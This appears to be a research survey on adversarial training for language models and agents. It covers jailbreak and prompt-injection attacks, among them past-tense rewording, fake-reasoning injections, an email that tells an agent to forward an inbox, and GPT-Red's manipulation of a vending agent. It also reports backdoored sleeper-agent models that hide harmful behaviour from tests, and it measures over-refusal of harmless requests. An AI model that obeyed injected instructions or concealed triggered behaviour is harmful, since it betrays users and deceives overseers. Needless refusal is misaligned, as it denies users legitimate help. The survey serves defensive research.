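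The second term has no lower limit. Reducing the probability of a harmful response from 1% to 0.1% lowers the loss by another 2.3, even though the response was already unlikely. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore nearly switch off the term once it falls below a cutoff. The alternative −log(1 − p_θ(h | x + δ*)) levels off by itself, since it is only 0.01 at a probability of 1%, but they found that it gave a considerably worse balance between safety and usefulness.

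### Searching for real prompts

R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), from *HarmBench* (2024), trains against attacks made of real tokens. During training, the attack repeatedly swaps tokens in the prompt, using gradients to propose swaps and the model to test them. One full search took 20 minutes on an A100 graphics processor for a model with 7 billion parameters. Eight new searches at each of 500 training steps would take nearly eight weeks on one processor.

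R2D2 avoids most of this by keeping a pool of 180 attack prompts and improving them as the model changes, an idea it takes from the "free" training of Shafahi and colleagues:

1. Draw eight prompts from the pool.
2. Improve each one with five search steps against the current model.
3. Update the model on the improved prompts and on ordinary conversations.
4. After every 50 updates, reset a random 20% of the pool to keep the prompts varied.

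R2D2 training took 16 hours on eight A100 GPUs. Token-search attacks then succeeded on 5.9% of harmful requests against the trained model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, a model of the same size with ordinary safety training. R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike the one used in training, such as those where another language model rewrites the request.

### Perturbing embeddings

Continuous adversarial training perturbs the embeddings instead of searching through text. Xhonneux and colleagues add a vector δᵢ to the embedding of each token in the harmful request, with ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε. They set ε to between 0.05 and 0.1 times the average size of the model's token embeddings. The inner loop takes ten gradient steps to make the harmful response more likely, similar to PGD for images, and the model then trains on the perturbed embeddings.

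An attack takes 20 forward and backward passes, compared with 2,570 for R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues calculate a 299-fold reduction over a whole training run. They assume that R2D2 trains for 2,000 steps with batches of 256, but *HarmBench* describes 500 steps with eight attack prompts each. By that description, R2D2's attacks take about 10 million passes, and the reduction is closer to 20-fold.

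On Zephyr-7B, an attack in which another model rewrites the request succeeded 10% of the time after continuous training and 40% after R2D2. Fine-tuning a smaller model, Gemma, on the same data without perturbations did not make it more robust, so the perturbations were essential there. The tests used only 40 harmful requests, so even an attack that never succeeded could have a true success rate of up to about 7%.

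### Perturbing activations

Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's internal activations. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) attack the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to. They reason that activations represent more abstract concepts than embeddings do, so perturbing them during training might remove the harmful behaviour more thoroughly.

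Sheshadri and colleagues use PGD at four layers spread through the network, with a separate ℓ2 bound at each. Their attack perturbs only the prompt positions, because the attacker and the model train on different responses. Earlier versions pushed the model away from the desired answer in any direction. Theirs pushes it towards a specific harmful response, and training with it worked about as well as the earlier method against some attacks and much better against others.

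These are attack success rates on Llama-3-8B. The last column adds perturbations of both embeddings and activations to the refusal training:

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token search | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Rewriting by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Starting the model's answer for it | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |

Refusal training without any inner attack produced most of the improvement in the first and last rows, unlike in the Gemma experiment. Only the perturbations helped against rewriting, but they also lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 63.9% to 61.3%. On Llama 2, R2D2 used about 36 times as many processor hours as this method.

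Circuit breakers also act on internal representations, but they don't push the activations towards harm during training, as latent adversarial training does before teaching the model to refuse anyway. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as fine-tuning the model until its representations of harmful content are orthogonal to those in the original model. The aim is that these representations no longer lead to a harmful answer. In the paper's tests, circuit breakers made answers to harmful prompts almost unreadable on three of four models. That is a drawback for users who expect a clear refusal, but it doesn't show that ordinary answers suffered as much.

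### Why perturbations that match no text might help

Perturbed embeddings generally match no real text, so continuous training relies on the resulting robustness carrying over to real prompts. *MixAT* (2025) mixes some real-text attacks into training so that it doesn't rely on this transfer alone.

Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under token-search attacks. Their p-value of 0.0075 implies that they compared only four models, all versions of Gemma, so the correlation is weak evidence about other models or other kinds of attack.

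Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, give a theoretical explanation. They study in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. Each prompt contains N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) with yᵢ = wᵀxᵢ, followed by a new x whose y the model has to predict. The model is a simplified transformer with linear attention and an embedding matrix. Training perturbs the embedded examples by up to ε, while the attacker at test time changes the last M raw examples by up to ρ each. They prove that the expected error under attack is at most

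O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1),

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. With the matrix held fixed, a larger ε lowers the first term, so training on perturbed embeddings limits the harm from changes to the raw input.

Their formula also shows how the trained model becomes robust. With one-dimensional inputs of variance 1, an embedding matrix equal to 1 and many examples, the prediction is roughly wx/(1 + ε²). At ε = 1 it is half the correct value, and at ε = 3 it is a tenth. The same factor reduces the effect of an attack that distorts the model's estimate of w. The model resists manipulation by responding less to its prompt, which also makes it less accurate on clean prompts.

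The theorem only partly explains what happens in chatbots. It applies to linear regression trained from a particular starting point on an upper bound of the adversarial loss, and its O(1) term doesn't shrink as ε grows. But the predicted trade-off does appear in Fu and Wang's experiments on language models. On Mistral-7B, continuous training reduced the success of token-search attacks from 74.6% to 7.4%. The model's win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model, fell from 91.0% to 15.8%. On Qwen2.5-7B, attack success fell from 71.2% to 20.6%, and the win rate fell much less, from 91.1% to 77.1%.

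The theory suggests that singular values should be neither very large nor very small, so Fu and Wang add a penalty on their variance. On Vicuna-7B, this version had a win rate of 65.1%, compared with 36.7% for ordinary continuous training, but was slightly less robust. But they also cut the weight of the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1, which alone could explain the gain in win rate. Changing the strength of the penalty made little difference.

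### Prompts far from the training set

An embedding perturbation stays close to one training prompt, but an attacker can word the same request in a completely different way. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had a language model reword harmful requests as questions about the past, with up to 20 attempts per request. The success rate against the R2D2 model rose from 23% to 98% when GPT-4 judged the answers, and from 21% to 56% when Llama-3 70B did. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but both results show a serious failure. The attack also worked on models without this kind of adversarial training, including GPT-4o, where success rose from 1% to 88%.

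In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) cite this failure and similar ones with translated requests as evidence that training sets cover too little of natural language. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), generates more varied prompts with a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. Given a harmful response, this model fills in a request that could have come before it. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, they generate 1,000 prompts and keep the 16 that work best against the target model. Continuous adversarial training then perturbs the embeddings of these prompts, with 20 or 40 gradient steps and, in practice, no norm bound.

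The table gives attack success rates on Llama-3-8B. An attack "by any method" counts as successful if at least one of five kinds of attack worked, one of which the table doesn't show separately. Compliance is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answers.

| Training | Token search | Rewriting | Random scrambling | Diffusion prompts | Any method | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
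| Original model | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Continuous | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Latent | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion prompts, no perturbation | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

On Qwen2.5-14B, at least one attack method succeeded against DAT on 18% of requests, compared with 93% for continuous training and 75% for MixAT. Varied prompts and perturbations each protect against attacks that the other misses. Random scrambling still succeeded 88% of the time against the model trained on diffusion prompts without perturbations.

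Most of DAT's advantage comes from the diffusion prompts, the same kind of attack it trained on. Against token search, it did slightly worse than continuous training. Hu and colleagues didn't test past-tense or translated requests, so their results don't show that DAT fixes the failures that motivated it.

More varied training prompts seem to help within this kind of attack. As the number of training prompts per behaviour rose from 1 to 16, the success rate of diffusion prompts fell from 54% to 22%. The effectiveness of the training prompts also mattered. After training on the 16 least effective prompts, 61% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 54% after training on the single most effective one.

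*Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested DAT and latent training on Llama-3-8B, scoring average harmfulness out of 100. On translated requests, the score fell from 10.0 to 4.1 with DAT and to 4.2 with latent training, so both methods carried over to other languages to some extent. Neither helped much against requests disguised as programming tasks, where the score fell from 22.3 to 19.0 with DAT and to 19.2 with latent training.

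Chen and colleagues attribute this to inner attacks that always target the same kind of harmful answer. Their own attack works without a target response. It learns a set of perturbations at an early layer that shift later activations strongly and in different directions, by maximizing the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix of shifts. Two shifts of length 1 give a nuclear norm of 1.41 if they point the same way and 2 if they are perpendicular, so maximizing it favors varied shifts. Training against these perturbations lowered the score on disguised programming tasks to 8.3. On Qwen2.5-7B, using the 64 most dissimilar directions protected the model as well as using all 512.

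### Refusing harmless requests

Adversarial training often makes models refuse requests they should answer. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it began with "Could you please". It also answered harmful requests phrased this way. Its training data consisted mainly of harmful requests phrased as commands, so the model had partly learned to refuse that phrasing. Standard tests missed the problem because they usually omit the chat format in which the model had learned to refuse.

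OR-Bench measures this over-refusal with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Chen and colleagues report these shares of wrongly refused prompts:

| Model | Original | Latent training | DAT | Target-free training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.6% | 21.5% | 15.4% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.0% | 38.4% | 27.4% | 19.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.2% | 4.7% | 3.3% | 4.2% |

Every method raised over-refusal on every model. Chen and colleagues' training data included 1,000 other prompts from OR-Bench, so the models may refuse unfamiliar borderline requests more often than the table shows.

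Patching a single weakness also increases wrong refusals. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mixture containing 5% refusals of past-tense requests, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 0%, but wrong refusals rose from 3% to 22%. With 2% refusals, the attack still succeeded 24% of the time, and wrong refusals rose to only 6%.

### Does model size matter?

*HarmBench* compared models of 7 to 70 billion parameters in six families and found no correlation between size and robustness within a family. Robustness differed widely between families, which suggests that training data and methods matter more than size. The benchmark counts attempts to carry out a harmful request, even failed ones, so that small models don't look safer just because they are less capable.

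These comparisons mostly concern ordinary safety training on models from 2023 and early 2024. The adversarially trained models in the experiments above have at most 14 billion parameters. DAT did better on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen than on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but the models also differ in family and original training, so the result can't be attributed to size.

### Behaviour that a trigger hides

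Adversarial training can also conceal a behaviour it was meant to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models, including one that made a model behave harmfully when the prompt indicated the year was 2024. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the hidden behaviour survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognize their triggers better, so they looked safe in tests but kept the harmful behaviour.

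If the inner attack finds prompts that cause the harmful behaviour without the real trigger, the model can lower its loss either by abandoning the behaviour or by limiting it more strictly to the real trigger. The loss favours abandoning the behaviour only if the attack also finds the trigger.

Latent adversarial training might remove a backdoor without knowledge of its trigger, because perturbing the model's activations might produce the harmful behaviour directly. Sheshadri and colleagues tested it on five models in which other researchers had planted backdoors activated by trigger phrases. They used preference training, which teaches a model to favour harmless answers over harmful ones, with and without latent attacks. A separate model scored the answers to prompts containing the trigger, giving safer answers higher scores. For four of the models, the scores ranged from −8.7 to −1.3 after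 preference training alone and from 0.0 to 2.8 with latent attacks. On the fifth, preference training alone strengthened the backdoor.

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that this solves the sleeper-agent problem, but they did not test the models from the original experiment. They also knew roughly what the hidden behaviour was and had examples of harmful text to aim for. Developers who don't know what a model might be hiding would lack such examples.

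Latent training may leave much of the unwanted capability in place even when the target is known. Sheshadri and colleagues also used it to help remove potentially dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking. Retraining the resulting models on two examples recovered 59.9% of the lost performance on average, compared with 74.7% for models trained without latent attacks.

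## Training language-model agents against learned attackers

A chatbot can defeat a jailbreak by refusing the request. Refusal works less well for an agent, a language model that acts through tools such as email, a browser or a file system. In a prompt injection, the user's request is harmless and the hostile instruction is inside data the agent needs. Suppose a user asks for a summary of today's emails, and one email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the agent stops when it reads that instruction, it protects the inbox but delivers no summary, so anyone could disable it by sending a similar email. The agent has to ignore the instruction and finish the summary.

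He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, write this goal as a reward for the agent,

r = U(1 − A),

where U is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and A is 1 if it carries out the attacker's. Both are 0 otherwise. An agent that writes the summary and also forwards the inbox gets 0, and so does an agent that does neither. Only the summary alone earns 1. Training methods differ mainly in where the attacks come from.

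### Fixed and collected attacks

StruQ and SecAlign, two early defences, train on attacks taken from templates or handwritten examples. As He and colleagues describe them, StruQ trains the model to respond to contaminated data as it would to clean data, and SecAlign trains it to prefer a response that serves the user over one that obeys the injection. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke all 12 published defences they tested, including StruQ and a successor to SecAlign, using adaptive attacks that succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

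Google used automated searches to collect attacks for training Gemini 2.5. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe the procedure:

1. Generate varied conversations that involve different tools and invented private data.
2. Search for injections that make the model leak the data, and use the successful ones to generate thousands more.
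3. Add a warning to the prompt so that the model resists the same injections, and keep the responses that carry out only the user's request.
4. Fine-tune the model on those responses, and train it further with reinforcement learning.

They then reran three kinds of attack search against the finished model. Across an email task and a calendar task, the attack success rate was on average 47 percentage points lower than for Gemini 2.0, but the size of the drop varied widely. On the calendar task, the success rate of a search over random-looking tokens fell from 98.6% to 0%. The rate for Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which one language model rewrites attacks and another scores them, fell only from 100% to 94.6%. Training had not included the calendar tool, but the other two searches' success rates fell more on the calendar task than on the email task, so the model's unfamiliarity with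 the tool doesn't by itself explain TAP's success.

Shi and colleagues also ran a weaker test on Gemini 2.5, replaying attacks that they had optimized against Gemini 2.0, using 1,799 prompts. The attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%, which made Gemini 2.5 look far more robust than it was.

### Training the attacker and the agent together

In self-play, the attacker keeps learning as the agent improves. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, built a small version of this called ARLAS. The attacker inserts text into a web page, and the agent tries to complete a task there without revealing the user's private data. If the data leaks, the attacker gets +1 and the agent gets −1. If the agent completes the task, it gets +1 and the attacker gets −1. If the agent fails or runs out of time, both get −1, so the agent gains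 nothing by giving up. Because of this last rule, the game is not strictly zero-sum, although the paper calls it that.

An agent that trains only against the newest attacker may forget how to resist older attacks. ARLAS therefore draws the agent's opponent at random from all earlier versions of the attacker, while the attacker always faces the newest agent. This training reduced the strongest attacker's success rate against Gemma 3 12B from 55% to 34%, compared with 41% when the agent trained against only the newest attacker.

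The gains were less convincing elsewhere. With Qwen3 14B, the strongest attacker's success rate rose from 12% to 17% over training. On AgentDojo, a separate set of agent tasks and attacks, success fell from 6.3% to 5.4% for Gemma and from 1.6% to 1.4% for Qwen. Those starting rates left little room for improvement, so the test is weak evidence of how well the training carries over.

### How GPT-Red learns to attack

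In July 2026, OpenAI described self-play on a much larger scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained an attacker with about as much computation as OpenAI used for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. They started from GPT-5.5 and converted ordinary training tasks, such as web research and coding, into places to practise attacks. Each round of self-play works as follows:

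1. Choose an environment, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and a defender model.
2. Choose an insertion point, usually the response from one tool, and a goal for the attacker, such as sending a secret key to an outside address.
3. Let the attacker test drafts on the defender, read the results and revise. It then submits one final attack.
4. Check that the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns zero.
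5. Insert the attack and let the defender continue its task from that point.
6. Calculate a separate reward for each side.
7. Update both models with reinforcement learning.

The insertion point and the validity check keep the attacks realistic. Someone who controls a web page can change its text but can't change how the agent's search tool works. Without these limits, the attacker could earn rewards by altering parts of the conversation that no outsider can reach, much as PGD can produce malware features that don't match any working program. The validity check uses programs and language models to confirm, for example, that an altered tool response still has the expected format.

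The attacker and defender have separate rewards so that the defender can't succeed by simply stopping. The attacker earns its reward by reaching its goal with a valid attack, while the defender must ignore the injection and solve the original task. Neither side succeeds if the defender abandons the task.

Using several defenders keeps the attacks varied. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow type of attack. Wallace and colleagues then trained an attacker against nine fixed models and replayed each successful attack on the other eight. Some failed, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for weaknesses specific to each model. The final GPT-Red trained against a range of earlier OpenAI models, up to and including GPT-5.5.

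GPT-Red also worked outside its training environments. Wallace and colleagues gave it scenarios from a 2025 public competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target, and it succeeded in more of them than the human competitors had. After practising in a simulation, it attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending-machine business in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item for resale at that price, and cancel another customer's order.

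### What the attacks did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6. This resembles Gemini's training on collected attacks, but with a much stronger source of attacks. OpenAI had trained its models on attacks from weaker predecessors of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2.

For testing, Wallace and colleagues held back the more successful half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, one dataset from each kind of task, and the whole domain of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. In a separate exercise based on the competition scenarios, GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks. GPT-Red's average success rate was below 4%, even without the safeguards that OpenAI adds around the model, so the result reflects the model's own robustness. The two results are compatible because the held-back attacks included ones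 chosen for their success, while the exercise counted every attempt.

The largest reported gain was against fake reasoning, in which the injected text imitates the model's private reasoning so that the model treats the attacker's plan as its own. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of these attacks, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1, which had substantial robustness training but was not trained against a learned attacker this strong. The two models also differ by several generations of other changes, so training against GPT-Red may not explain the whole gain.

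A more serious limitation is that GPT-Red both helped train GPT-5.6 and tested it. A success rate below 4% shows that GPT-5.6 resists the kinds of attack GPT-Red tends to find, but another attacker might find different ones. In the Go experiments, programs that beat the attackers they had trained against still lost to newly trained attackers. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack in the competition dataset, after one grading error was corrected. This evidence is more independent, but the attacks were fixed in advance, and Gemini 2.5 had looked much safer against fixed attacks than against attacks found by a new search.

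### When a better attacker gives worse training

He and colleagues tested whether the attacker that breaks the most tasks also produces the best training data. They used two existing attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which both use reinforcement learning to write injections. They ran each tool on 560 training tasks, trained agents on the successful attacks, and tested the agents on 40 tasks from AgentDojo.

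They trained the agents in two ways. Imitation teaches an agent to repeat the actions that the original model takes on clean data, while reinforcement learning lets it act for itself and applies the reward r. The tests used three attacks absent from the training sets: a fixed attack that imitates chat formatting, TAP, and a genetic search. The table gives the highest success rate among the three, along with results for PIPETTE's own attack tool:

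| Agent | Attack tool | Training tasks broken | Hijacked after reinforcement learning | Hijacked after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 68.75% | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | PIPETTE | 70.54% | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RL-Hammer | 25.18% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PISmith | 27.32% | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 41.07% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

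PISmith succeeded against Qwen on twice as many training tasks as RL-Hammer, but reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks gave Qwen a much weaker defence. PISmith also gave the weaker defence in both Llama comparisons, but not when Qwen learned by imitation. There were only 40 test tasks, so the gap between 27.5% and 47.5% for Qwen with reinforcement learning is eight tasks, and the other three gaps are one or two tasks each. He and colleagues also chose tasks on which simple attacks already worked against the undefended Qwen model, so the percentages don't estimate how often attacks would succeed in general.

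They attribute this to the tools repeating a few tricks in different words. Rewarding an attacker for success does not push it to find a second trick while the first still works. Both tools encourage variety but measure it by wording, which an attacker can change while using the same trick. Training on thousands of rewordings may therefore teach the agent to resist only one trick.

PIPETTE's attack tool rewards new methods instead. A language model describes how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. The tool turns these descriptions into vectors, the columns of a matrix X, and finds a dictionary D of 32 recurring strategies by minimizing

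½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁.

The first term makes combinations of the strategies reproduce the descriptions. The second keeps most entries of Γ at zero, so that each description uses only a few strategies. For a new attack, another language model judges how fully the known strategies explain it, which gives a score E between 0 and 1. The attacker then earns a bonus of

S(1 − E),

where S is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. A successful attack with a score of 0.25 earns a bonus of 0.75, while a familiar one with a score of 1 earns none. The tool updates the dictionary every 25 training steps, so a new trick stops paying once the attacker has used it for a while.

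As a check, He and colleagues measured how well each tool's strategies explained the unseen chat-formatting attacks. On Qwen, the score levelled off near 0.20 for RL-Hammer and reached about 0.60 for PIPETTE. This supports their explanation, though they have not checked the judge's scores against human ratings. PIPETTE's tool also collected more successful attacks than the other two, so the extra data may partly explain its better defences. Comparing equally large sets of attacks would separate the effect of the strategies from that of the amount of data. Because PIPETTE's tool also broke the most training tasks, the results don't suggest that a high success rate is harmful in itself.

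### Teaching the agent which steps were wrong

The reward r gives an agent the same zero for obeying an injection as for resisting it and then giving up. PIPETTE's defensive training adds more specific feedback. It first teaches the agent to check whether new data contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's request. It then scores each token that the agent produces by

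log [ p(token | told to ignore the injection) / p(token | told to obey it) ].

If a token has a probability of 0.6 under the first instruction and 0.2 under the second, the score is log 3, or about 1.1, and training makes the token more likely. A token that fits the attacker's plan better gets a negative score. The developers add these instructions only during training, when they know where the injection is.

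The next table shows the full method's results on the same 40 tasks, with about 250 attempts per task for each search. Meta-SecAlign is the successor to SecAlign, and SecOPD trains a model to match a teacher that sees the data without the injection. OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS-20B to prioritize developers' and users' instructions over text from tools.

| Model | Added training | Hijacked by TAP | Hijacked by genetic search | User's task completed, genetic search |
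|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0.0% | 2.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0% | 70.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | None | 50.0% | 92.5% | 85.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% | 82.5% |

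PIPETTE had the lowest hijacking rates on all three models, but the attacks were written by a model with only 4 billion parameters, using general instructions that nobody had adapted to PIPETTE. A stronger or better-informed attacker could succeed more often. PIPETTE also collects attacks only once, against the original model, so its training can't cover weaknesses that appear after the agent changes.

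### Whether ordinary performance has to suffer

Shi and colleagues report that adversarial training made Gemini harder to attack without a noticeable loss of general ability. They cite Gemini 2.5's score of 1392 on a public chatbot leaderboard, level with other leading models. The score is weak evidence about how the training affected general ability, because the leaderboard doesn't compare Gemini 2.5 with a version trained without it.

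Adversarial training can make smaller models much worse at tasks without attacks. The original Llama-3.1-8B completed 40.2% of such tasks in AgentDojo. After training on attacks from RL-Hammer or PISmith, it completed between 25.8% and 29.9% with reinforcement learning and about 16% with imitation. PIPETTE's full method avoided this loss. Llama completed 41.2%, and Qwen3-4B improved from 61.9% to 64.9%. In the ARLAS experiments, Gemma's success rate without attacks rose from 38% to 56%, but training on the tasks alone raised it to 59%, so the adversarial part may have slightly reduced the gain.

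Gemini's finding is therefore plausible, but it depends on how developers train the model. Adversarial training also probably harms performance less in agents than in image classifiers. Image classifiers lose accuracy partly because they learn to ignore faint patterns that an attacker can reverse but that help to classify clean pictures. An agent rarely needs to obey commands found in a web page to complete its user's task. However, a model that has learned to ignore all such commands would fail when a user asks it to follow instructions in a document.

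### The model and the safeguards around it

Companies also put safeguards around their models, such as filters and added warnings, and published attack success rates often include the effect of these safeguards. On Gemini's calendar task, a warning against revealing private information reduced TAP's success rate against Gemini 2.0 to 10.8%. Against the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5, TAP succeeded 94.6% of the time without the warning and 6.2% with it. Most of the protection in this test came from the warning, but it could also stop an agent from sharing information when the user wants it to.

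Anthropic published separate figures for its browser agent in late 2025, and VentureBeat reported similar ones from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. These are the attack success rates with and without safeguards:

| Model | Test | Model alone | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | Calendar task, TAP | 94.6% | 6.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | Browser, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
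| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Graphical interface, within 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |

Readers can't use these rows to rank the models, because the tests differ and use different measures of success. The Opus 4.5 figures are the share of individual attacks that succeeded, while the Opus 4.6 figures are the chance that at least one of 200 attempts works. Results also depend on the setting. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed, even without any safeguards.

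Results from mid-2026 are much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Safeguards outside the model may have contributed to that result, so it can't be credited to the model alone. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 2.3%. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic describes the later Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external test of injections hidden in data. These results compare whole models, so they don't show how much adversarial training contributed.

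The number of attempts can matter as much as the model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes an earlier Gray Swan test in which attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time. The observed rate is much lower, so some scenarios must resist almost every attempt while others fail after only a few. GPT-5.6's rate of below 4% is also an average over attempts, so a persistent attacker could still usually succeed on a few tasks.
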